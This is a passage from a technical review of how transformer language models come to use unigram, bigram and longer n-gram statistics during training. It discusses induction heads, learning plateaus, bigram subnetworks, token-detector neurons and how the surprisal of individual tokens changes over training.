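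Belrose and colleagues report entropies for the Pile of 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams. A model that has learned only token frequencies can therefore lower its loss by up to 0.85 bits per byte, or 29%, by learning bigrams. A second word of context usually helps much less. In Jurafsky and Martin's *Wall Street Journal* experiment, it helped only about a quarter as much as the first.

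Extra context can never raise the entropy of the next token, but the reduction from each added token can become very small. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) bases its theory on the hypothesis that the entropy falls as a power law of the context length. For example, if the gap between the entropy with n tokens of context and its limit were proportional to 1/√n, a second token would close 29% of the gap left after the first, while a fifth would close only about 5% of that same gap.

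Longer contexts also come up less often. The gradient for a bigram adjustment includes the frequency of the previous token as a factor, while the gradient for a trigram adjustment includes the frequency of the previous two tokens together. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of a text, "on the" accounts for 0.15% of positions, and "sat" comes before one in 500 cases of "on the". A batch of 32,768 tokens then contains nearly 2,000 examples of what follows "the" and about 49 of what follows "on the", but an example of what follows "sat on the" appears only about once in ten batches.

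A neural network can apply some of what it learns from "sat on the" to "stood on the". This should help a great deal with long contexts, but the network first has to learn that "sat" and "stood" are similar.

Any sensible learner would follow this order to some extent, because a context that has occurred only once is a poor guide to what usually comes next. But lack of data can't explain why Pythia learns unigram frequencies before bigrams. Pythia-1B's predictions were closest to the unigram distribution at step 128, after it had trained on 268 million tokens. If 6% of those were "the", the model had seen the word about 16 million times, more than enough to learn which words tend to follow it. The model had made only 128 updates by then, so the delay must come from how gradient descent learns. Scarcity of examples is a much more plausible part of the explanation for 5-grams.

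### The distributional simplicity bias

Neural networks that classify images also seem to learn simple statistics first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, describe these statistics as moments, which are averages of the input values and of their products. For images, the first-order moments are the average brightness of each pixel. Second-order moments measure whether two pixels tend to be bright together, third-order moments involve three pixels, and so on.

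Refinetti and colleagues trained the same network, from the same starting weights, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and on three artificial versions of it. The crudest version matched only the averages and pairwise relations of the pixels in each class. The other two used images from generative networks, which also captured some higher-order statistics. The researchers tested every network on real photographs. The network trained on the crudest version did as well as the one trained on photographs for about the first 50 steps. With the two more realistic versions, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. So the network apparently gained nothing from the additional information in real photographs early in training.

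The researchers also mathematically analyzed a single artificial neuron that separates two classes with a straight line. During training, the line first depends on the difference between the averages of the two classes, then also on their pairwise statistics, and finally on higher-order statistics as well. The neuron improves by using more information about the data to choose its line, rather than by learning a more complicated kind of rule.

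Refinetti and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. This suggests that the bias does not come from random starting weights, which tend to average out fine detail in the input. They conjectured that the distributional simplicity bias applies to classification in general, and left language for later work. Next-token prediction is also a form of classification, with one class for each token in the vocabulary.

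Belrose and colleagues supply an argument for why the order should be so common. They write the loss as a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by using its derivatives there. For an input x that is a single number with average μ, the expansion is:

average loss = L(μ) + ½ × L″(μ) × average of (x − μ)² + ⅙ × L‴(μ) × average of (x − μ)³ + …

L(μ) is the loss on the average input, and L″ and L‴ are the second and third derivatives of the loss. The later terms contain the moments in increasing order, measured from the average. The formula is exact if the loss is smooth enough for the series to converge. Many networks have sharp corners and don't meet this condition, but smooth functions can approximate these networks as closely as desired.

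The step from this formula to an order of learning is heuristic. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, higher moments tend to be smaller. There are also more of them, but Belrose and colleagues expect these two effects roughly to cancel, so that the factors ½, ⅙, 1/24 and so on make the later terms small at the start of training. This assumes that the derivatives are well behaved in an untrained network. As training goes on, the derivatives come to match the structure of the data, which makes the later terms larger. Belrose and colleagues think it natural to suppose, but do not prove, that these terms become important in order.

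They do prove that the moments of text are n-gram frequencies. To turn text into numbers, we can represent each token by a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of only "the" and "mat", the text "the mat the" becomes:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0)

The average of the first number over many texts is the probability that a text starts with "the". The fourth number is 1 if the second token is "mat". The product of the first and fourth numbers is 1 only if the text starts with "the mat", so its average is the probability of that bigram. Products of three numbers give trigram probabilities in the same way. Belrose and colleagues also prove that if two collections of text have the same n-gram statistics up to some order, their token embeddings have the same moments up to that order. If networks learn low-order moments first, a language model should learn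 unigrams before bigrams and bigrams before trigrams, which is the order their tests on Pythia suggest.

However, this theorem uses "n-gram" more broadly than the checkpoint studies do, to mean any combination of n tokens at particular positions, whether or not they are neighbours. "The" at position 3 and "dog" at position 90 form a second-order statistic, just like "the dog". The theory gives a reason why models learn pairs before triples, but not why they learn neighbouring pairs before distant ones. Models probably learn neighbouring pairs first because, in ordinary text, neighbouring words usually carry much more information about each other than distant words do.

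### N-grams in the weights and n-grams in the text

A language model can learn during training that "Francisco" often follows "San" and store this in its weights. It can also pick up an n-gram from its context. Suppose a story introduces a Mrs Quillory, and the tokeniser splits her name into "Quill" and "ory". The next time "Quill" appears, "ory" is a very good guess, even if the name never occurred in the training corpus. The n-gram models in the checkpoint studies count n-grams only in the training corpus, so they can't capture this kind of prediction.

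Transformers usually make such predictions with induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and makes the tokens that followed them more probable. It depends on another head in an earlier layer:

1. At each position, the earlier head copies in the previous token. The position of "ory" then contains a record that "Quill" came before it.
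2. When "Quill" appears again, the induction head puts most of its weight on positions whose record matches "Quill". It copies the token it finds there, "ory", into the prediction.

Bietti and colleagues studied both kinds of n-gram together. They generated sequences from a vocabulary of 65 characters, mostly using the bigram probabilities of Shakespeare's text, which are the same in every sequence. Each sequence also had a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but that character varied between sequences. To predict it, a model had to find an earlier occurrence of the trigger. A two-layer transformer predicted these characters with more than 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in all sequences and about 95% if they varied. A one-layer transformer reached only about 55%.

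A simplified version of the two-layer model learned the Shakespeare bigrams first and took longer to develop the induction head. To investigate the delay, the researchers froze some of the weights for the first 300 steps. The attention weights learned nothing until the model had learned its output matrix, which converts a fetched token into a prediction. The output matrix could learn without them, because even an equal average over the whole text contains some information about the right token. After that, changes in attention began to affect the loss, and the second layer seemed to learn before the first.

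The same dependency probably delays stored trigrams. Fetching the previous token doesn't lower the loss until later layers can use it, and those layers have little to learn from while that token makes up 1% of the average they receive. This problem doesn't delay bigrams because the current token is available from the start.

### Why learning can stall between stages

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, designed a task with no bigrams to store. They generated each sequence from its own randomly chosen table of bigram probabilities, usually with a vocabulary of two or three tokens. A model could predict well only by counting within the current sequence. The best estimate that token v follows token u is:

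(number of times v has followed u + 1) ÷ (number of times anything has followed u + vocabulary size)

If the vocabulary has two tokens, and v has followed u in three cases out of four, the estimate is 4/6, or 0.67. The added counts move the estimate closer to equal probabilities when there are few examples.

A two-layer transformer learned this task in stages. It began by giving every token equal probability, and its loss soon dropped to the level of a model that counts how common each token is in the current sequence. The loss stayed near that level for a long time, then dropped almost to the best possible value as an induction head formed. On a trigram version of the task, a model with three heads per layer also passed through a bigram stage. Models with one head per layer never did better than a bigram model.

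The unigram stage apparently slowed the model's learning. Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on sequences in which counting single tokens was no better than guessing. For instance, if each of two tokens is followed by itself 80% of the time, both are equally common in the long run. These transformers skipped the long pause and learned the bigram method much faster, even when the researchers tested them on the original kind of sequence. This agrees with Meister and colleagues' finding that translation models can skip learning token frequencies first.

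Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why training can pause at a partial solution. They show that the gradient almost vanishes there, even though a better solution exists. The four-sentence corpus about cats and mats illustrates the reason. It contains "the" eight times. Four cases come after "on", and "mat" follows in two of them. The other four start a sentence, and "mat" never follows. A bigram model therefore predicts "mat" with a probability of 1/4 after every "the":

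| Context | True probability of "mat" | Bigram prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on the" | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| "The" at the start of a sentence | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 |

The two contexts are equally common, so the errors cancel for any weight that has the same effect in both. If no part of the model responds to the word before "the", this is true of every weight, so the gradient is zero. The model would predict better if it used the earlier word, but a small change to any one weight brings no immediate improvement.

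Varre and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer transformer that counts n-grams within the current text. They construct a bigram solution by switching off the heads that would fetch earlier tokens, and do the same for other orders. They call these solutions near-stationary points because the gradient reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely long texts and infinitely large weights. The proof shows that training can stall for a while near these points, but not that it must reach them. They suggest that the curvature of the loss or random differences between batches eventually move training away from these points.

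They trained a transformer with two heads in its first layer on in-context trigrams, with a vocabulary of five tokens. At first, both heads spread their attention weight evenly over the earlier tokens. When the loss next levelled off, both heads put their weight on the previous token, so the model was counting bigrams and one head was redundant. The loss fell again when one head shifted its weight to the token two positions back.

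Once a model starts to leave a plateau, its progress can speed up quickly. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) analyse a tiny transformer that has to learn two rules: a simple 4-gram rule, which copies the token two places before the current one, and an in-context bigram rule, which requires an induction head. They prove that the model learns nearly all of the 4-gram rule while at least 99% of the loss on the in-context bigram rule remains. A plateau follows, and then the induction head emerges suddenly.

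The main reason is that the 4-gram rule selects a token by its position, while the induction head has to match tokens by their content. The weight that selects by position changes at full speed from the start. The strength of content matching is the product of two weights that both start close to zero. Each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so they grow exponentially. If they start at 0.01, they take between six and seven doublings to reach 1, and most of the visible change comes in the last two or three. Starting at 0.0001 would make the plateau before this change about twice as long. The plateau also lasts longer if the text is longer or if the induction rule contributes less to the total loss.

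In this case, the model learned a stored 4-gram before an in-context bigram, so when a model learns a rule depends on how it has to find the relevant token as well as on the number of tokens in the rule. But the result applies to a model with six trainable parameters, trained one layer at a time, and copying one token is far easier than learning a full table of 4-gram probabilities.

A trained model can use several context lengths at once. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes small transformers whose induction heads give more weight to earlier positions that match more of the current context. Suppose a match with the latest token adds 3 to a position's attention score, and a match with the token before it adds another 2. The softmax then gives a position that matches both tokens about seven times the weight of one that matches only the latest (e² is 7.4). If the text contains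 many partial matches and only one full match, the partial matches still have considerable influence. This is somewhat like backoff, except that the model mixes the context lengths instead of switching abruptly between them.

Real language models don't seem to pause between n-gram phases as these small models do. Their predictions become more like those of a 5-gram model while they are still becoming less like those of a unigram model. One likely reason is that ordinary text contains an enormous number of n-grams with very different frequencies. A model may learn what follows "of the" long before it learns what follows "beneath the". Even if it learned each n-gram suddenly, the average over thousands of them would look smooth. Induction heads are different because one mechanism can handle every repeated token. Edelman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that both small and large language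 models acquire this ability abruptly.

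## Do models use n-gram statistics or only resemble them?

The peaks might come in this order even if the model doesn't use n-gram statistics. N-gram models predict better with more context, so the five of them range from crude predictors to fairly good ones. As a neural model gradually learns to use its context better, its predictions at each point in training will most resemble those of the n-gram model that uses context about as well, however the neural model works inside.

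To show that a model uses bigram statistics, and not only that its predictions resemble them, we have to find a part of the model that computes which tokens tend to follow the current one. We also have to show that changing that part changes the predictions accordingly.

### Ordered peaks without n-gram stages

A short calculation shows how strong this objection is. Imagine a predictor that starts from token frequencies and then increases the influence of its entire context at a single rate:

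log P(token given its context) = log P(token) + c × pointwise mutual information

The pointwise mutual information here covers all the text so far, and c rises from 0 to 1 during training. This predictor has no bigram stage, because it never relies on the previous token alone.

Suppose that log frequency has a variance of 9 across the test tokens. The previous token contributes 4 to the variance of the pointwise mutual information, the three tokens before it contribute 2, 1 and 0.5, and all earlier text contributes another 0.5, for a total of 8. If these contributions are uncorrelated with one another and with frequency, the predictor has these correlations with the n-gram models:

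| c | Unigram | Bigram | Trigram | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The unigram correlation is highest at the start, and the bigram correlation peaks when c is 0.5. In general, the peak for each n-gram model comes at:

c = variance contributed by the n-gram model's context ÷ variance contributed by the whole context

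This gives 0.75 for trigrams, 0.875 for 4-grams and about 0.94 for 5-grams. A longer n-gram always covers more of the context, so the peaks come in order. The predictor also reproduces the trade-off in Michaelov and colleagues' regressions, where the unigram weight falls as the 5-gram weight rises. So neither pattern alone is evidence of an n-gram mechanism.

But real models seem to differ from this predictor, which never correlates most strongly with the bigram model, whatever variances we choose. In every row of the table, its highest correlation is with either the unigram or the 5-gram model. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the models that Chang, Tu and Bergen trained for a time correlated more strongly with bigram predictions than with any others. This suggests that those models actually learned to use the nearest token before they benefited much from earlier ones.

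Shared mistakes would be even better evidence that models use n-gram statistics, because learning to predict well would not by itself lead a model to repeat an n-gram model's errors. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models favoured high-probability n-grams even where these were wrong. This tendency persisted, and may have grown, as models became larger and were trained on more data. Michaelov and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether regressions like theirs can predict how prone a model is to such errors.

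### Text that contains only n-gram statistics

The artificial text from Belrose and colleagues allows a more direct test because it largely removes cues from grammar and topic. The Pythia models' loss on both unigram and bigram text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The low point came earlier on unigram text than on bigram text, and the loss there was higher.

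The two kinds of text have the same token frequencies, so a model that had learned only frequencies would have the same average loss on both. Because the models had lower loss on bigram text, they must already have learned something about which tokens follow which. They may not have learned it pair by pair, though, since a general tendency to expect nouns after "the" would also lower the loss on bigram text.

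The loss probably rises after its low point because the model uses longer contexts, which help with real English but mislead it here. In Pythia-12B, the loss increased across the first few tokens of the sequence, which fits this explanation. The first token of a unigram sequence, or the first two of a bigram sequence, could just as well come from real text, so earlier context can mislead the model only after that.

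Belrose and colleagues attribute the final fall in loss to in-context learning. Early Pythia-12B checkpoints had about the same loss throughout a sequence, while later ones had lower loss towards the end, after more examples of the sequence's statistics. On unigram text, some of this improvement within a sequence was present by step 1,000, and it grew after step 8,000. On bigram text, it appeared only after step 8,000, although the loss had started falling again thousands of steps earlier. In-context learning may therefore not explain the start of that fall. The models could also still have been improving their stored knowledge of bigrams.

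The loss on trigram and 4-gram text never rose. The trigram curve levelled off at about the time the unigram and bigram curves were rising, which Belrose and colleagues take as a possible sign of a weaker version of the same effect. Trigram and 4-gram text is closer to real English, so a model that gets better at English should also get better at predicting it, whether or not the model stores trigrams. The researchers also counted these longer n-grams in only a subset of the Pile, so many contexts probably had just one or two recorded continuations. If so, the generated text would often copy stretches of real documents.

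### Why the low point and the correlation peak can differ

The low point in loss on bigram text need not come at the same step as the peak in bigram correlation on natural text. The four-sentence corpus about cats and mats shows why. After "on the", a bigram model uses only "the", so it gives half of its probability to "cat", "dog", "bird" and "child", which never follow "on the" in the corpus. A trigram model gives them nothing. Suppose that a neural model has moved halfway from the bigram predictions to the trigram predictions:

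| Next word after "on the" | Bigram model | Halfway model |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| floor, roof | 1/8 each | 3/16 each |
| cat, dog, bird, child | 1/8 each | 1/16 each |

Text generated by the bigram model often contains "on the cat" and "on the dog". On this text, the halfway model's average surprisal after "on the" is 2.96 bits, compared with 2.75 for the bigram model, so moving towards trigrams has made its predictions worse. On the original sentences, the same move lowers average surprisal from 2.5 bits to 1.92.

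The correlation with the bigram model, meanwhile, hasn't changed in this context. In the original sentences, only "mat", "floor" and "roof" follow "on the", and the halfway model gives each of them 0.58 bits less surprisal than the bigram model does, a constant gap that doesn't affect the correlation. Over many contexts the gap would vary and the correlation would eventually fall, but it could easily keep rising for a while after the loss on bigram text starts to increase.

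### Subnetworks that make bigram predictions

Another approach is to look for bigram predictions inside the model. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters for sets of weights that produce bigram predictions by themselves. The search works as follows:

1. Freeze the trained weights and multiply each one by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called its mask value.
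2. Train the mask values to bring the model's predictions as close as possible to the bigram probabilities, with a penalty for keeping many weights.
3. Gradually push every mask value towards 0 or 1, so that the search ends with each weight either kept or removed.

The researchers always kept the token embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the weights that rescale vectors between layers.

The full models' surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.58 to 0.74, while the best subnetworks reached 0.96 to 0.99. The fit stopped improving at about 10 million weights regardless of model size, and much smaller subnetworks did nearly as well. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 1.4 million of the model's 805 million weights (0.17%) reached a correlation of 0.959. Its generated text included "the best way to see the best way to the same time", much like the text Chang, Tu and Bergen's models generated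 at step 1,000.

Chang and Bergen also removed the bigram subnetwork and kept the rest of the model, which greatly increased the loss on unseen text. Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 large produced only line breaks. Removing a random set of weights with the same size and distribution across the model had almost no effect. They also trained "optimal" subnetworks to preserve as much as possible of each model's own predictions with few weights. Removing one of these did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork, although the optimal one was always slightly larger.

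The two kinds of subnetwork also shared many weights. In Pythia-1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights were also in the optimal one, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. The surprisals of optimal subnetworks with very few weights correlated more strongly with bigram surprisals than with the original model's. Bigram prediction is apparently one of the best uses of a transformer's weights when it can keep only a small fraction of them.

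### What the subnetworks are evidence of

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. A search that can keep or remove each of 805 million weights has an enormous number of combinations to choose from, and it might assemble a bigram predictor from weights that never worked as one. Chang and Bergen checked this by repeating the search on models with random weights. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B, with no penalty on the size of the subnetwork:

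| Version of Pythia-1B | Correlation with bigram surprisal |
|---|---|
| Full trained model | 0.632 |
| Best subnetwork of the trained model | 0.987 |
| Best subnetwork with random layers but trained embeddings and unembedding matrix | 0.986 |
| Best subnetwork with all weights random | 0.896 |
| Trained embeddings and unembedding matrix alone | 0.628 |

Training the layers between the embeddings and the unembedding matrix made almost no difference to the fit. Much of the bigram information must therefore be in those two components, and the search only has to find a way to connect them. Training the middle layers might matter more for small subnetworks, which have fewer weights.

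The removal experiment is better evidence because it tests how the trained model works. It shows that these weights are very important, but not that they are specifically for bigram prediction. If they supplied only the bigram part of the prediction, a model without them should still be able to use the topic and the earlier words, and should do worst on words like "Francisco" after "San". Instead, the models' text collapsed completely when the weights were removed.

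A more likely explanation is that the weights do something that all later predictions depend on. A transformer starts with a vector for the current token and has to end with one that predicts the next token. Chang and Bergen found that the first layer makes a large part of this change, and that the bigram subnetworks, whose weights are most concentrated in the first feed-forward block, reproduce it. Their results are consistent with the full model making a bigram prediction at an early layer and then correcting it, but Chang and Bergen don't claim that this happens.

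Across checkpoints of Pythia-1B, the bigram subnetworks matched bigram predictions best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's bigram correlation had peaked. The model seems to have kept learning about bigrams while its predictions became less like a bigram model's, so the fall in correlation doesn't mean that it had forgotten them. This continued learning could also help explain why the loss on bigram text began to fall again before in-context learning was visible.

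The bigram information became more spread out later in training. A subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of about 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses the same weights for subtler predictions.

### Neurons for particular tokens and trigrams

Other evidence comes from single neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied neurons in the feed-forward blocks of OPT, a family of transformers from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These blocks process each position separately. A neuron in these blocks outputs either exactly zero or a positive number, so it is easy to tell when it is active. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its output, to the vector at that position.

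Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if five or fewer tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it was active at least 95% of the time when those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 of these, mostly in its first half. Together they covered more than 10,000 tokens, since a typical detector responds to several forms of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

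The researchers compared the vector each detector adds with the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it makes more or less likely. One detector responds to "weather" and makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely, much like a row in a bigram table. It also makes "weather" itself less likely. More than 80% of the detectors reduce the probability of their own tokens in this way, apparently removing information about the current token as the model prepares to predict the next one.

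Other neurons responded to small sets of trigrams, up to 50 each. A neuron that is active only after three particular tokens could store what a 4-gram model does, the probabilities of the token that comes next. As with the token detectors, larger models had more of these neurons, and the number of trigrams they covered rose sharply at 30 billion parameters.

Larger models therefore have more n-gram detectors, even though Michaelov and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models move further from short n-grams. The two findings come from different model families, but they are consistent if large models store more n-grams and also use many other sources of information. In that case, how closely a model's predictions resemble n-gram statistics is a poor guide to how much n-gram information it contains.

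But detectors may not be the usual way to store n-grams. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which rescales its vectors at a different point in each layer than the other OPT models do, didn't show the same pattern of neurons reserved for a few tokens. A model can presumably spread the same information across many neurons, where this method would miss it. Voita and colleagues also didn't remove any detectors to see whether the predictions changed. They searched for detectors only in finished OPT models, so we can't tell from their results whether the detectors form around the n-gram peaks.

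### Matching each prediction to an n-gram rule

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) asked how much of a finished model's behaviour n-gram statistics can describe. He trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. He compared their predictions with those of 378 rules built from counts in the training text.

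Each rule uses up to seven tokens of context. For each token, it either requires an exact match, leaves the token out, or allows any token in its place. In the small corpus, a rule could turn the context "sat quietly on the" into "sat, any word, on the". This matches two sentences, one continuing with "mat" and the other with "floor", so the rule gives each continuation a probability of 1/2. An ordinary 5-gram model would find only "mat".

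For every prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. That rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token in 79% of cases on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

These figures are best read as an upper bound, because the choice of rule depends on the model's answer. Suppose that one rule agrees with the model on half of the tokens and a second rule agrees on the other half. Picking the better rule each time gives 100% agreement, although neither rule does better than a coin toss. To predict what the model will do, we would have to choose the rule in advance, and we would sometimes choose the wrong one. (The bound isn't quite strict, since Nguyen picked the rule with the closest probabilities, which doesn't always have the same top token.)

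A single rule fixed in advance gives a more realistic comparison. Stupid Backoff with up to seven tokens of context agreed with the model in 56.7% of cases on TinyStories and 43.9% on Wikipedia. Some of this agreement occurs because both predictions are correct, since the neural models predicted the actual next token about 70% of the time on TinyStories and 55% on Wikipedia. Nguyen calls the rules descriptive and not explanatory, because they can't be used to predict which rule will fit.

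Predictions with the same top token can also differ greatly in their other probabilities. Nguyen measured the difference with the variational distance, the share of probability we would have to move to turn one set of predictions into the other. On TinyStories, the average distance was 27% for the best rule and 47% for Stupid Backoff. On Wikipedia, it was 39% and 60%.

During training on TinyStories, the distance between the model's predictions and those of the best rule with up to four tokens of context fell and later rose, while the distance for the best rule with six or seven tokens kept falling. This extends the pattern to longer contexts and more flexible rules, but the similar-quality objection applies equally.

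Nguyen also gave the finished TinyStories model single tokens with no other context and compared its predictions with the bigram probabilities. The two were close for common tokens but much less so for rare ones. During training, the model had almost always had more than one token of context, so it had learned to make good bigram predictions with little direct training on that task. But bigram probabilities are roughly the best possible predictions from a single token, so any good predictor should come close to them, however it works.

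### The evidence for each order

Models clearly use unigram statistics, rather than only resembling models that do. Researchers have found parts of trained models that carry token frequency information, and changing those parts altered the models' predictions as expected. Cho and colleagues changed tokens' average probabilities by editing rows of the output matrix, and Kobayashi and colleagues shifted GPT-2's predictions from common words to rare ones by removing a single vector.

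Transformers very likely learn and keep information about which token follows which. Their lower loss on bigram text, the subnetworks and the token detectors all support this. Whether they have a distinct bigram mechanism is less clear. A sharper test would remove a candidate set of weights and check whether the loss rises most on the tokens that bigrams predict best. Michaelov and colleagues leave to future work whether bigram circuits persist in Mamba and RWKV, so the only evidence so far for those models is that their outputs resemble n-gram predictions.

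Large OPT models have neurons that detect specific sequences of three tokens, but the effect of these neurons on predictions is untested. For the 4-gram and 5-gram peaks, most of the evidence comes from model outputs alone. A model that combines grammar, topic and a few memorised phrases could produce the same peaks without anything like a 5-gram table.

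## How does the surprisal of individual tokens change between phases?

The surprisal of a single token can move in the opposite direction to the average. Take the second "is" in "What he is is a liar". "Is" is a very common word, but it rarely follows itself, and it hardly ever follows "he is". Only the word "What" makes it a good guess. With invented probabilities, the n-gram models might score it like this:

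| Model | Context it uses | Probability of the second "is" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | none | 1/50,000 | 15.6 bits |
| Unigram | none | 1/128 | 7 bits |
| Bigram | "is" | 1/4,096 | 12 bits |
| Trigram | "he is" | 1/8,192 | 13 bits |
| 4-gram | "What he is" | 1/16 | 4 bits |

If a neural model matched these predictions in turn, its surprisal for the token would fall by 8.6 bits in the unigram phase, rise by 6 bits over the next two phases, and then fall by 9 bits. Real models mix several context lengths, so their surprisal should rise and fall less sharply. The last fall also depends on the sentence. If the text were "I think he is is a liar", with the word repeated by mistake, longer context wouldn't help and the surprisal would probably stay high.

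### Sudden changes in a smooth average

Chang and colleagues measured the surprisal of a million unseen tokens in context throughout each of their five training runs. Average surprisal fell smoothly and almost identically in all five, while the surprisal of many individual tokens rose or fell suddenly. A 6-bit rise in one token out of a million changes the average by 0.000006 bits. The average would jump visibly if thousands of tokens changed in the same direction at the same step, but they change at different times, and some rise while others fall.

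Fehlauer and colleagues grouped tokens by frequency, part of speech or final surprisal, and found that the average loss of each group also fell almost steadily.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested whether sudden changes in single tokens add up to the smooth average. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss of each test token:

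loss at step t = final level + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. The change is halfway done at step τ, and λ sets how abrupt it is. The drop is negative for a token whose loss rises. When the researchers aligned the curves by τ, the changes had much the same shape. The values of τ varied enormously, with many tokens changing early and progressively fewer changing later. Using one shared shape and the τ values, the researchers could closely reproduce how fast the average loss fell throughout training.

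They also found that surprisal changed earlier, on average, for frequent tokens and for tokens that the model could predict from a short context. This matches the order of the n-gram phases.

However, an S-shaped curve can rise or fall but not both, so this method finds only one main change per token. It would miss some of the changes for "What he is is". *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) allows for several changes by splitting each change in loss according to the directions in which the weights moved. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. Grouping them by their curves along particular directions also picked out the examples that required carrying a digit.

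### Five measures of a learning curve

Chang and colleagues fitted a flexible curve of 25 segments to each token's surprisal, plotted against the logarithm of the training step. They then described each token with five measures:

- **Final surprisal** is the average surprisal over the last quarter of training.
- **Variability over steps** is the standard deviation of surprisal over the same period.
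- **Age of acquisition** is the logarithm of the step at which the fitted curve first gets halfway from the surprisal of a random guess to its own lowest point.
- **Forgettability** is the total of all the rises in the fitted curve, each measured from a low point to the next high point.
- **Variability between runs** is the average squared distance between the token's fitted curves in different runs.

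If the second "is" followed the table exactly, its forgettability would be 6 bits. Its lowest surprisal would be 4 bits, so the halfway point would be 9.8 bits. The curve first passes this level on its way down to 7 bits, so the age of acquisition would fall in the unigram phase, even though the model later gets much worse at predicting the token before it improves again.

The first four measures were fairly consistent between runs, with correlations from 0.65 for variability over steps to 0.98 for final surprisal. A token's whole curve in one run was also typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens, which leaves about 700 closer curves among the million tokens.

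This figure reflects the level of each curve as well as its rises and falls. A token whose surprisal ends at 1 bit is far from one whose surprisal ends at 12 bits, even if neither curve jumps. But the researchers also show matching peaks and dips. One example is "lane" after "so fast", in an advertisement that has already mentioned a program called fastlane.

The runs had different starting weights and saw the text in different orders, so a peak that recurs at the same point can't come from one unusual batch. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it reaches a particular state, perhaps because they depend on earlier learning. The runs shared a learning-rate schedule, which could help synchronise the changes but wouldn't explain why one token's surprisal rises while another's falls.

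### Frequency and nearby words

Chang and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the five measures from properties of the text. They started with the logarithm of the token's frequency and added its 5-gram log-probability, after subtracting the part that frequency predicts. The other four predictors were the length of the context, how common its words were, the variety of words found near the token in the corpus, and the token's part of speech. The table gives the share of variance explained:

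| Measure | Frequency alone | Added by 5-gram probability | All six predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5 points | 61.2% |
| Variability over steps | 24.8% | 5.0 points | 31.5% |
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1 points | 78.1% |
| Forgettability | 8.3% | 14.9 points | 27.2% |
| Variability between runs | 19.5% | 4.2 points | 28.1% |

Frequent tokens had lower values on all five measures. The effect on age of acquisition is strong partly because of how that measure is defined. A random guess has a surprisal of 15.6 bits and no token can go below 0, so the halfway point that counts as acquisition is never lower than 7.8 bits. A token that makes up more than about 0.45% of the text reaches that point as soon as the model predicts from frequency alone. For such tokens, age of acquisition mostly reflects when the model learned token frequencies.

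Forgettability depends more on nearby words. Among tokens of similar frequency, those less probable after the previous four tokens tend to show larger rises in surprisal during training. We would expect this if models first predict from frequency and then correct those predictions using context. But all six predictors together leave nearly three quarters of the variance in forgettability unexplained, and allowing the numerical predictors to interact explains little more. The move from unigrams to longer n-grams is therefore probably only one of several reasons for these rises.

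In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) used n-gram counts to predict when Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters would learn particular facts. For each fact, he compared how strongly unigram, bigram and trigram counts favoured the right answer over an alternative. He counted a fact as learned only once the model's preference for the right answer stayed above a threshold, so a temporary early lead didn't count. The predicted training step was typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

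In an experiment with an artificial language, Picozzi also randomly assigned otherwise identical facts to shallow or deep evidence. With deep evidence, shorter contexts gave no hint of the answer. Among the facts learned relatively early, those with deep evidence took about 4.3 times as many steps to learn as those with shallow evidence. Because the assignment was random, this experiment gives stronger evidence than the regressions do that needing a longer context itself delays learning.

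### Improbable tokens that seem to be learned early

In regressions that accounted for frequency, Chang and colleagues found that tokens with a higher 5-gram probability had a slightly *later* age of acquisition, although we might expect models to learn more predictable tokens first.

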